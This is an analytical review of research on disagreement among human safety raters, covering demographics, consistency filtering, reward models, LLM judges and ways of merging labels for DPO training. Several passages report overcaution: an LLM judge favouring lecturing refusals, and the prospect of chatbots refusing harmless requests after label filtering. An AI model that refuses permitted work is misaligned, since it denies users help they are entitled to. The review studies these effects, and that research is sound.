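Li and colleagues also tested how well models could predict one person's scores on 50 new prompts. GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 26 points with no examples, 25 with the group's average scores on the other 100 prompts, and 20 with that person's own scores on those 100. GPT-5 did no better with the same personal examples. Personalisation removed about a quarter of the error, but it required 100 ratings from each person, and a 20-point error can still be the difference between "mostly fine" and "fairly harmful".

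### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a description of its members. Suppose people in group A call 30% of responses unsafe on average and people in group B call 36% unsafe, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. About two-thirds of the people in group A would then call between 15% and 45% of responses unsafe.

With 100 raters from each group, the six-point difference would be statistically significant. Yet if you picked one person at random from each group, the one from B would be stricter only 61% of the time. For groups of equal size, each average lies three points from the overall average, and the share of variation that membership explains is

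$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 15^2} = \frac{9}{234} \approx 4\%$$

Predicting every rater's strictness from the overall average would give a typical error of 15.3 points. Using the average for the rater's own group would reduce the error to 15.0 points.

Real figures are close to these. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examined eight safety datasets, including PRISM and the larger DICES set. They used a multilevel model like Homan's and grouped countries into cultural zones with similar answers to the World Values Survey. Age, gender and ethnicity together reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 5%, and so did cultural zone. The demographic traits as a set and cultural zone each had a statistically significant effect in six of the eight datasets.

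### Predicting individual raters

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether raters' demographics improve predictions of their individual labels. They started from the system of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, which has a separate output layer for each rater, and added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group. The data were about 112,000 labels from 5,002 people who had judged whether online comments were toxic. As a control, the researchers also assigned raters to groups at random. The table gives F1 scores for three of the groups.

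| Raters | No group layer | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

Real demographic groups were no more useful than random ones, and the difference was not significant for any group tested. This may be because the system had already learned from each person's own labels, which left demographics little to add. Demographics might still help with raters who were not in the training data.

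Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether raters' demographics help a model predict their ratings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five datasets, including the smaller DICES set, and gave it either each rater's age, gender, race and education or a code identifying the rater. For raters in the training data, demographics improved predictions slightly and the code improved them much more. For new raters, demographics made almost no difference.

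In a further analysis, the apparent benefit of demographics came mainly from raters whose combination of traits nobody else shared. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as a code would, so the model learns how she rates rather than how Hispanic women rate in general. This result may not apply everywhere, since all the raters lived in the United States, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which demographics worked better than codes.

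A rater's demographic group is also a poor guide to how much they agree with a model. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of the 350 DICES conversations with those of 112 people. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the median person and 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen people. The standard deviation of individuals' agreement with GPT-4 was 0.107 across all raters and ranged from 0.075 to 0.132 within the ten groups formed by race and gender. If race and gender explained who agreed with GPT-4, the spread should have been clearly smaller within groups than across all raters.

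Movva and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-4 treated every group alike, because they had so few raters per group that they could easily have missed a real difference. For Latina women, chance alone could have produced a correlation anywhere from 0.44 to 0.64.

GPT-4 also failed to predict which conversations Black, Asian or Latino raters would find more unsafe than White raters did. GPT-4 is old, but newer models have similar trouble. In 2026, Saakyan and colleagues asked two small reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict the majority judgement of raters from four broad cultural regions. On the only dataset tested that covered all four regions, the models did not reliably do better than answering "unsafe" every time. Asking a chatbot to answer as a member of a group is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting raters from that group.

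### From different raters to different models

There is less evidence that changing the raters changes the trained model. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters' first language, age and education affected how well hate-speech detectors performed, but those were classifiers rather than chatbots. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters left out of their training data almost as well as those of raters included in it. This suggests that replacing individuals within one fairly uniform pool changes little, but it doesn't show what would happen if the replacements came from a different population. More recently, researchers have tested this more directly by tuning language models on separate groups' ratings.

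The effect of raters' backgrounds probably depends on how developers merge the labels. In the lynching conversation, 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called the conversation unsafe. A majority of five randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe 25% of the time if all five were White and 84% of the time if all were Black. Majority vote would therefore widen the gap from 34 points to 59, while soft labels would keep it close to 34.

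Saakyan and colleagues classed about 10% of items in most of the datasets as culturally sensitive, meaning that a majority in exactly one of the four regions would probably call the item unsafe. One such item was a post that called the Catholic Church disgusting and asked how long it would take to "wise up". All five raters from more traditional countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from more secular countries did.

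The 10% figure is rough because it includes panels as small as three people, which can differ by chance. When Saakyan and colleagues required stronger evidence, the share fell to about 3%. Even so, a model trained on one region's labels could score well on a general safety test and still handle religion or sexuality in a way that offends people elsewhere.

### Whom to recruit

Recruiting raters by group makes most sense when the content concerns that group, or when a product will serve people whom the current raters don't represent. For a single item, it is practical to detect only large differences between groups. A developer needs about 30 raters per group, slightly more than DICES had, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one over lynching. Detecting a gap between 30% and 36% with the same probability takes about 960 per group.

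No developer can afford to pay 30 raters per group for every item. Saakyan and colleagues suggest using a fine-tuned classifier to pick out the items that need a varied panel. The better of their two classifiers reached an F1 of 0.72 when separating culturally sensitive posts from posts that every region considered safe. Labeling every post sensitive would have scored about 0.67, so the classifier needs improvement. They also recommend asking raters where they were born or have lived longest, because someone's current country may reflect a recent move.

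If there is no particular reason to expect groups to disagree, the money is better spent on more people. When opinion on an item is evenly split, the share of "unsafe" votes has a standard error of 22 points with five raters and 11 with 20. The size of the whole pool matters as well. If individual strictness varies by 15 points, as in the earlier example, the pool's average strictness has a standard error of 4.7 points with ten people and 1.5 with 100, even if both pools provide 1,000 ratings. Homan and colleagues accordingly advise developers on a tight budget to give each rater fewer items and each item more raters. A random draw from a broad population will also provide much of the variety that quotas are meant to secure, except for small minorities.

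Lived experience is the better criterion for coded threats and for slurs that are current only in one community. Race is a rough proxy for such experience, as seven of the 23 Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe. Asking people directly what they have been through is more accurate. But experience doesn't affect everyone's ratings in the same way. In PluriHarms, people who had encountered more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while an earlier study described by Homan and colleagues found that people who often saw others being targeted were *less* likely to call posts toxic. Developers therefore shouldn't simply adjust upwards the ratings of people without this experience.

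Expertise should matter more than demographic balance when the answer depends on facts or a written policy. A pharmacist will judge whether a dose is lethal better than 100 members of the public, however carefully a developer balances them by age and race. The DICES experts are a less clear case because they also define the guidelines that other raters follow. When they flagged conversations that most raters had passed, they may have recognised real dangers or merely known the company's rules better.

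## Is disagreement error, unclear rules or a difference in values?

Suppose three of five raters prefer the lock-picking lesson and two prefer the refusal. The vote doesn't show why the two preferred the refusal, and the right way to handle the disagreement depends on their reason.

| Why the two raters objected | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They judged the user's question instead of the responses | Error | Train the raters or explain the task better |
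| They read "slightly less harmless" more strictly than the others did | Unclear rule | Rewrite the rule |
| They understood the rule but think no chatbot should teach lock-picking | Different values | Decide whose view counts |

More training won't help annotators apply a rule that has two reasonable readings. Rewriting a rule may get annotators who disagree with it to comply, but the developer should recognize that it has overruled them. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites earlier research in which managers of annotation projects often treated all low agreement as error, although widespread disagreement more likely means that the task is ambiguous or impossible.

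The causes can also overlap. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the principle that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but clarifying it requires choosing one idea of freedom over others.

### Reading the disputed pairs

One way to find out why raters disagreed is to read the comparisons they disagreed about. *Diverging Preferences* did this for two preference datasets. It counted a pair of responses as contested if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. In MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, 39% of about 10,000 pairs were contested, compared with 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters per pair.

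The researchers sorted the disputes into ten causes in four classes. A dispute can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What an unclear request meant | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
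| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model was able to help | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | An answer or a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The zeros for HelpSteer2 probably reflect its prompts, since MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. In MultiPref, disputes where both responses refused were four times as common as disputes where only one did, so a guideline that specifies only *when* to refuse would leave many of these disputes unsettled. Some of the safety disputes also resemble a choice between an answer and a refusal. In one, a response listed acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and the other said there were none.

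The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' errors, but this goes further than their evidence. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, and no category covers a rater who wasn't paying attention. When one response has 356 words and the other 53, length is a plausible reason for a split vote even if one rater chose at random. The three researchers who classified the same disputes also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

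Asking raters why they disagreed gives more direct evidence. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, raters reviewed their own disagreements. At first, they had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked answers that were different but equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, usually because raters read a comment differently and accepted each other's readings as valid.

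### How reward models and model judges treat contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses clearly different scores when raters agree on the better one and similar scores when raters are split. The models in *Diverging Preferences* did not do this. One, trained on merged HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one. The gap was still 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most raters had called the pair a tie.

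The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify contested pairs, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored 0.46, and one trained on every individual vote scored 0.44. In theory, training on individual votes should produce a gap of only 0.41 for a three-to-two vote, provided the model has seen the votes on that pair. For a new pair, it has to predict disagreement from the text alone, and these models apparently didn't learn to.

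The team's alternative gives each response an average score and a spread, like the distributional preference learning described earlier, but it also learns how strongly each rater preferred the winner. A gap of at least 1.5 between the scores represents a strong preference. Suppose response A scores 0.5 higher than response B on average. If the standard deviation of the gap is also 0.5, the model predicts that 2% of raters will strongly prefer A and almost none will strongly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 1.5, it predicts that 25% will strongly prefer A and 9% will strongly prefer B. This version predicted choices as accurately as the ordinary model. It scored 0.62 at detecting contested pairs in MultiPref, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for deciding which individual pairs to set aside.

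Language models acting as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner in 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 74% of the contested ones. Its verdicts on contested refusals also followed a pattern:

| Feature of a response | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complies, when the other response refuses | 68% | 18% |
| Refuses and encourages professional help | 77% | 12% |
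| Refuses in judgemental language | 65% | 25% |
| Refuses with a clear statement of inability | 22% | 71% |

The last three rows compare one refusal with another. The judge favoured refusals that criticised the user over refusals that didn't, although OpenAI's rule-based rewards penalise such criticism. Refusals that lecture tend to be longer, so length may explain part of the preference. Either way, a developer who followed a policy of short, neutral refusals would have scored worse with this judge. The results date from 2024, and current judges may have different biases.

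### Inferring each rater's rules

Oesterling and colleagues, most of them at Apple, try to work out what rule each rater is following from the labels alone. They don't ask raters for reasons, because explanations take time and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Their method, Annotator Policy Models, has four steps:

1. A language model reads many chatbot conversations and lists every word or phrase that bears on safety. The researchers merge similar items, so "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.
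2. Software marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. The marks are meant to be purely factual. They record that a text mentions a weapon, without judging whether the mention is harmful.
3. For each rater, the researchers fit a simple model that predicts "unsafe" from the concepts present. One version adds up weights. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if the text has concept 1 and concept 2, or concept 3". Both predict "safe" unless something in the text counts against it.
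4. The researchers compare two raters' models and list the rules that appear in only one of them.

For the lock question, the rule fitted to one rater might be "picking technique", and the rule fitted to another might be "picking technique and someone else's property". Comparing the rules would show that the raters disagree about users locked out of their own homes. The developer could then add that case to the guideline.

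To check the method, the researchers had GPT-4o label texts under two sets of instructions, one treating weapons as safe and the other treating drugs as safe. The fitted models correctly reflected this difference. The researchers also edited texts to remove the concepts that triggered an "unsafe" prediction, and in most cases the rater's verdict then matched the fitted model's. However, some edits only added a disclaimer.

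The researchers then compared five language models as raters of responses about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models disagreed on the labels for 10% to 20% of the responses, including pairs from the same developer. The researchers suggest that people would probably disagree more. The five models are old, some are small, and the dataset has no detailed guideline, so this range may not apply to current models given a full written policy.

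According to the paper's abstract, the fitted models predict model raters' labels with more than 80% accuracy, but the detailed results range from 71% to 83% across two datasets. They were therefore wrong about 17% to 29% of the labels, which is at least as much as most pairs of raters disagreed, so some apparent differences between two raters' rules could come from poor fits. The rule version also tended to miss harm. For one rater, it caught only 47% of the responses the rater had called unsafe.

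### Three patterns in human ratings

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted a separate model to the ratings of each of the 123 raters in the smaller DICES set, and compared each model with one fitted to the experts' labels. They found three patterns among raters who called a conversation unsafe when the experts called it safe.

| Pattern | Researchers' diagnosis | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rater reacted to the user's harmful message, although the reply was safe | Misunderstood task | Tell raters more clearly to judge only the reply |
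| The rater thought it inadequate to change the subject without refusing or correcting the user | Unclear policy | State whether deflection is enough |
| The rater thought follow-up questions invited more harmful talk | Unclear policy | State when the chatbot may ask them |

A developer can act on each of these findings. A majority vote would have hidden them, and a kappa score would have shown only that something was wrong.

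Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why, so their diagnoses are less certain than the patterns they found. They took individual raters' objections to deflection as evidence of an unclear policy, but a rater who wants a chatbot to challenge a racist remark may understand the policy and disagree with it. When they fitted models to the majority labels of different demographic groups, they treated a very similar objection as a difference in values. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later talked warmly about nature and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Most millennial raters called this unsafe, and most older raters did not.

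Developers can also reduce ambiguity by testing a guideline before the main work begins. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers tried theirs on about 50 samples, answered raters' questions and revised the text. Five people then labelled each item, and all five gave different labels only about 1% of the time. The pilot was a good idea, but the 1% figure is poor evidence that it removed the ambiguity. The researchers argue that unclear rules would have produced far more scatter, so the remaining disagreements must be real. However, an ambiguous rule usually has two plausible readings, not five, so it would split the raters into two groups. Even if five people chose at random among five labels, they would all differ only 3.8% of the time.

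### Asking the same person twice

All of this assumes that raters have a view to discover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this before deciding how to merge labels or preserve disagreement. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer political questions without having an opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. The examples come from PRISM, and each row shows one person's ratings of the same exchange on different occasions.

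| Kind | Meaning | Example | Scores | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
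| Measurement artefact | The rater is confused or not paying attention | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that people who lead insurrections aren't good | 63, 85 | Train on it and preserve differences |

The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

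Some of these cases may also have a more ordinary explanation. PRISM's sliders showed no numbers, and the score for a plain greeting might depend on whether the three replies beside it were livelier or worse.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers looked for pairs that asked for nearly the same thing. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' harm scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

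That rater's scores don't seem to follow a principle. But raters as a group also scored the first prompt higher, with an average of 80 against 65 for the second. The wording may have influenced them, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or they may have thought that rapidly increasing a reactor's reactivity was more dangerous than maximising its power. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

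### A questionable measure of inconsistency

To study the effect on harm labels, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each rater. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

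Each random set contains as many scores as the theme, and each theme needed at least five ratings from that person. A ratio well below 1 is supposed to indicate stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 is supposed to indicate weak preferences or none.

This measure has a serious problem because PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of very different severity, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose two people rate five prompts about weapons, ordered from mildest to most severe, and the average variance in random sets is 1,000 for both.

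| | Scores | Variance | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Rater 2 | 80, 80, 85, 90, 90 | 25 | 0.025 |

Rater 1 put the prompts in a sensible order and spread them across the scale, but would count as having weak or no preferences. Rater 2 gave nearly the same score to all prompts about weapons, and would count as highly consistent.

This may also explain the paper's finding that less consistent raters found the prompts less harmful (the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues infer that raters with unstable judgements tend to be more permissive. But people who give low scores to mild prompts tend to have both a lower average and more variation within a theme, however stable their views are.

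The paper reports that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Its appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

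The flipped labels come from simulations in which five raters voted on each prompt. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. If the simulations used all 150 prompts, 17 is about 11% of the labels, and the two counts together are 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure. Even 11% would matter for a safety dataset if the measure identified the right raters.

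### Does filtering remove minority views?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' race, gender, age, politics, religion and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency, so the filter shouldn't single out any of these groups. When developers test consistency by repeating questions, a rater who consistently holds an unusual view will also pass. But the researchers acknowledge that a strict threshold can exclude valid judgements, and they did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

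However, people who share a minority view need not belong to the same demographic group. If inconsistent raters are mostly lenient, excluding them removes much of the lenient view of harm, whichever groups they belong to. And if raters score worse on the measure for distinguishing mild cases from severe ones, a chatbot trained on the remaining labels could well refuse more harmless requests.

Filters that compare each rater with the majority are riskier, because they treat an unusual opinion as a sign of poor work. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested ways of removing spammers, people who submit labels without doing the task. With most methods, removing more raters reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. The spammers these methods could reliably identify tended to answer in a fixed pattern, so their answers were often less random than those of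 honest raters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, describes this kind of cleaning as a second point, after labelling itself, at which minority perspectives disappear.

*ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging raters by whether each rater's own labels are consistent, which protects people whose views are unusual but coherent. A rater who alone recognises coded threats would pass this test despite disagreeing with the majority. A spammer who marks everything "safe" would also pass, so a developer needs to include some items with obvious answers to catch people who aren't reading.

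Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project to check raters' consistency would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. With 20 repeats, a rater who is truly consistent 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 70% to 90%, so the test can identify people who answer at random but can't rank the others. It also can't detect someone who misreads a rule the same way every time.

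### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

If disagreement came mainly from carelessness or ignorance, experts with a detailed guideline should largely agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested this with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Four language models answered invented messages from people with mental health problems, and each psychiatrist rated all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

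Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists differed most over responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over those that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. The difference between these types of risk was fairly small, with typical deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points, but seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm.

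In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical frameworks. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was generally satisfied if it couldn't. Rater B wanted the person to go on to seek help, and therefore counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. Rater C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its users. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and that averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds.

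They also doubt that discussion could settle the disagreement. There may be no correct answer, since, as Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." An adjudicator would have to make a rater abandon a defensible approach. The psychiatrists had already calibrated their ratings, and any agreement reached under further pressure might only reflect conformity.

Raters agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", the study's main example of a conflict of values. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and gave high scores only when the model explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A, whose average was 3.8, was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning less agreement than expected by chance, but a consistent difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative.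 If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1.

The rubric seems to explain at least part of this gap. A score of 4 required a "clear role statement" as well as a recommendation of professional care when warranted, which favours Rater C's reading. A score of 2 was for responses that both lacked a disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A response that lacked a disclaimer but sensibly recommended a doctor did not fit any score, so each psychiatrist had to improvise. The disagreement seems to come as much from an unclear rule as from a difference in values.

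The harm ratings may also contradict Jafari and colleagues' claim that Rater C saw the most potential for harm, which they treat as part of a coherent, demanding outlook. In the published rubric, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", and Rater C's average was 4.73, the highest of the three. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, Rater C saw the least harm. The interviews still show that the three had different priorities, but the scores fit those priorities less closely than the paper suggests. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't distinguish stable differences between the psychiatrists from the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

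Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical framework before they begin, so that each rating can be traced to the approach behind it. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. Choosing those weights is harder for a general chatbot, because the next user could be curious or in danger.

To find out how much of the dispute over boundaries came from the rubric, the researchers could have the same psychiatrists rate the responses again with the factor rewritten as two questions, whether the response says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help when needed. The psychiatrists would probably agree much more closely on both questions. They might still disagree about whether a reply to a suicidal person *should* open with a disclaimer, and rewording the questions would not settle that.

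## Majority vote and kept disagreement compared in trained models

Some votes will stay split even after a developer has removed careless labels and clarified the rules. Researchers can test how the treatment of those votes affects a model by merging one set of ratings in several ways and training a model on each version. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, and also varied the raters, the rating scale and the training method.

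### One set of ratings

Ali and colleagues took prompts about gender from existing safety and bias collections and had a small chatbot without safety filtering answer them. They sometimes instructed it to reply as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. They selected 1,761 prompt-response pairs, and 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, rated five pairs each.

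Raters used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to judge whether each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful and stereotyped. They saw a short definition of each quality but no worked examples, so the task was closer to descriptive than to prescriptive annotation. Every pair had at least two raters, with an average of 3.1. Raters gave different answers in about 85% of cases, although this figure counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers.

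The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly with DPO, treating better-rated responses as chosen and worse-rated ones as rejected. All seven were "uncensored" or similar versions, so there was plenty of toxicity to reduce. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of each new response from 0 to 1 and marked whether it was emotionally aware. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

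### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If 40% of women called a response toxic, about 35% of men would, so the gap is smaller than the paper's phrase "18% less toxic" suggests. Conservative and Black raters found the responses more emotionally aware than liberal and White raters did.

To see whether such differences reach a model, Ali and colleagues trained separate copies on equal numbers of ratings from each group.

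| Ratings used for training | Measure | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's, compared with men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals', compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters', compared with Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The differences were about 3 to 5 points out of 100, and all three were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the seven models. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that changing the raters changes a language model. But the researchers trained all seven models on ratings from the same people and ran no control that divided raters at random, so agreement between the models can't rule out a chance difference between two samples of raters. Only 138 participants were Black, which limits the comparison involving them to 690 ratings from each group.

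The direction of the results is also hard to interpret. Black and conservative raters saw more emotional awareness in the original responses, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower. GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect White and liberal raters' views of emotional awareness more closely. Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, but a Black rater might prefer the model that GPT-4o-mini scored lower.

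### Five ways of merging the toxicity ratings

For the main comparison, the researchers used everyone's toxicity ratings and changed only how they merged them. They don't give the size of each training set, but the design shows roughly how many labels each method had. The figure for full consensus is estimated from the 85% disagreement rate.

| Way of merging | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
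|---|---|---|
| All ratings kept | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Ratings averaged and rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One random rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did and about six times as much as full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority vote and consensus weaken alignment by suppressing minority perspectives.

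The amount of data could explain much of this. Full consensus left about a twentieth as many labels as keeping every rating, and a model trained on so few examples would probably change little even if no rater held an unusual view. Keeping every rating also gave the model about three times as many labels as majority vote. If each model went through its data the same number of times, the larger set also produced more training steps, which moved the model further from its starting point.

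Averaging is more informative because it used the same number of labels as majority vote and still achieved 0.071 of the 0.084 gain. It also erases separate viewpoints, since ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, just as two ratings of 3 do. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from capturing how strongly people felt, and much less from keeping their views separate. Averaging lets a strong minority objection affect the label. If three people rate a response's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the majority label is 2 and the average is 3.

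The researchers broke ties at random, which also put majority vote at a disadvantage in this study. If an item has only two raters and they disagree, the "majority" label is just one rater's answer, picked at random. Three raters tie when each chooses a different point on the scale, which would happen 48% of the time if they answered at random. Ties may be why majority vote did barely better than picking one rater. It might have done better with more raters or fewer options.

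*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) shows how much a rule for ties can matter. In MultiPref, two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers rate each comparison, and the two experts disagreed half of the time. Depending on the rule for ties, the expert and crowd labels gave opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. In the 2,885 comparisons where neither pair of raters was split, the figure was 9.2%. Yet under four of the five rules Jha tried, the experts and the crowd ranked six chatbots identically. An average can stay the same while many individual labels change, which is a reason to be careful with average toxicity too.

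### Finer scales and another training method

Ali and colleagues also converted the five-point ratings to coarser scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the five-point scale was about 22% more effective than the binary one. (The paper gives almost the same p-value, 0.014, for the five-point scale's lead over each of the others. One lead is more than twice as large, so one of these values may be a misprint.)

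This fits the idea that strength of feeling matters, but again the amount of data may have changed. The binary version left out every "neutral" rating. A coarser scale also produces more ties, and DPO can't learn from a tie. If ratings were spread evenly, two responses would get different ratings 80% of the time on a five-point scale and 50% of the time on a binary one. Also, nobody in the study rated on a binary scale, and people forced to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" might draw the line somewhere else.

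The last experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Both methods trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, both qualities | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both qualities | −0.020 | +0.029 |
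| DPO, toxicity only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, emotional awareness only | About −0.146 | +0.083 |

DPO's large lead doesn't necessarily mean that GRPO is a poor method. GRPO needs a score for every new response, and the paper bases those scores on human ratings but doesn't make clear how it scores a response that nobody has rated. If new responses inherited a rating recorded for the prompt, every response in a group would have the same score and the model would learn nothing from that group.

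The bottom row matters more for comparing merging methods. Models trained only on ratings of emotional awareness became less toxic by about 0.146, nearly as much as models trained on majority votes about toxicity. So a large part of the drop may come from moving an uncensored model towards politer text, whichever question the raters answered. That makes the drop a weak test of how faithfully a model learned the raters' judgments about toxicity.

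Toxicity is an even weaker test of whether a model represents minority views. A chatbot that answered every prompt with "I'd rather not discuss gender" would score close to zero on toxicity, but it wouldn't represent anyone's views and would refuse many harmless questions. To test representation, the researchers would have to ask people from the minority to judge the finished models, or compare the models' predictions with the votes of raters who weren't in the training data.

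### Comparisons with the same amount of data

A few newer studies keep the amount of data the same and find smaller differences. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between raters is a good way to choose training data. Six raters had labelled each of 6,920 social media posts as sexist or not. For each post in the training set, the majority label became the chosen answer and the opposite label the rejected one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o with DPO on different selections of these pairs.

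| Training pairs | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.4 |
| Evenly split votes only | 665 | 65.3 |
| Unanimous votes only | 554 | 80.0 |
| Unanimous votes only | 1,661 | 82.1 |
| Half of the pairs, with the highest agreement | 2,768 | 81.9 |
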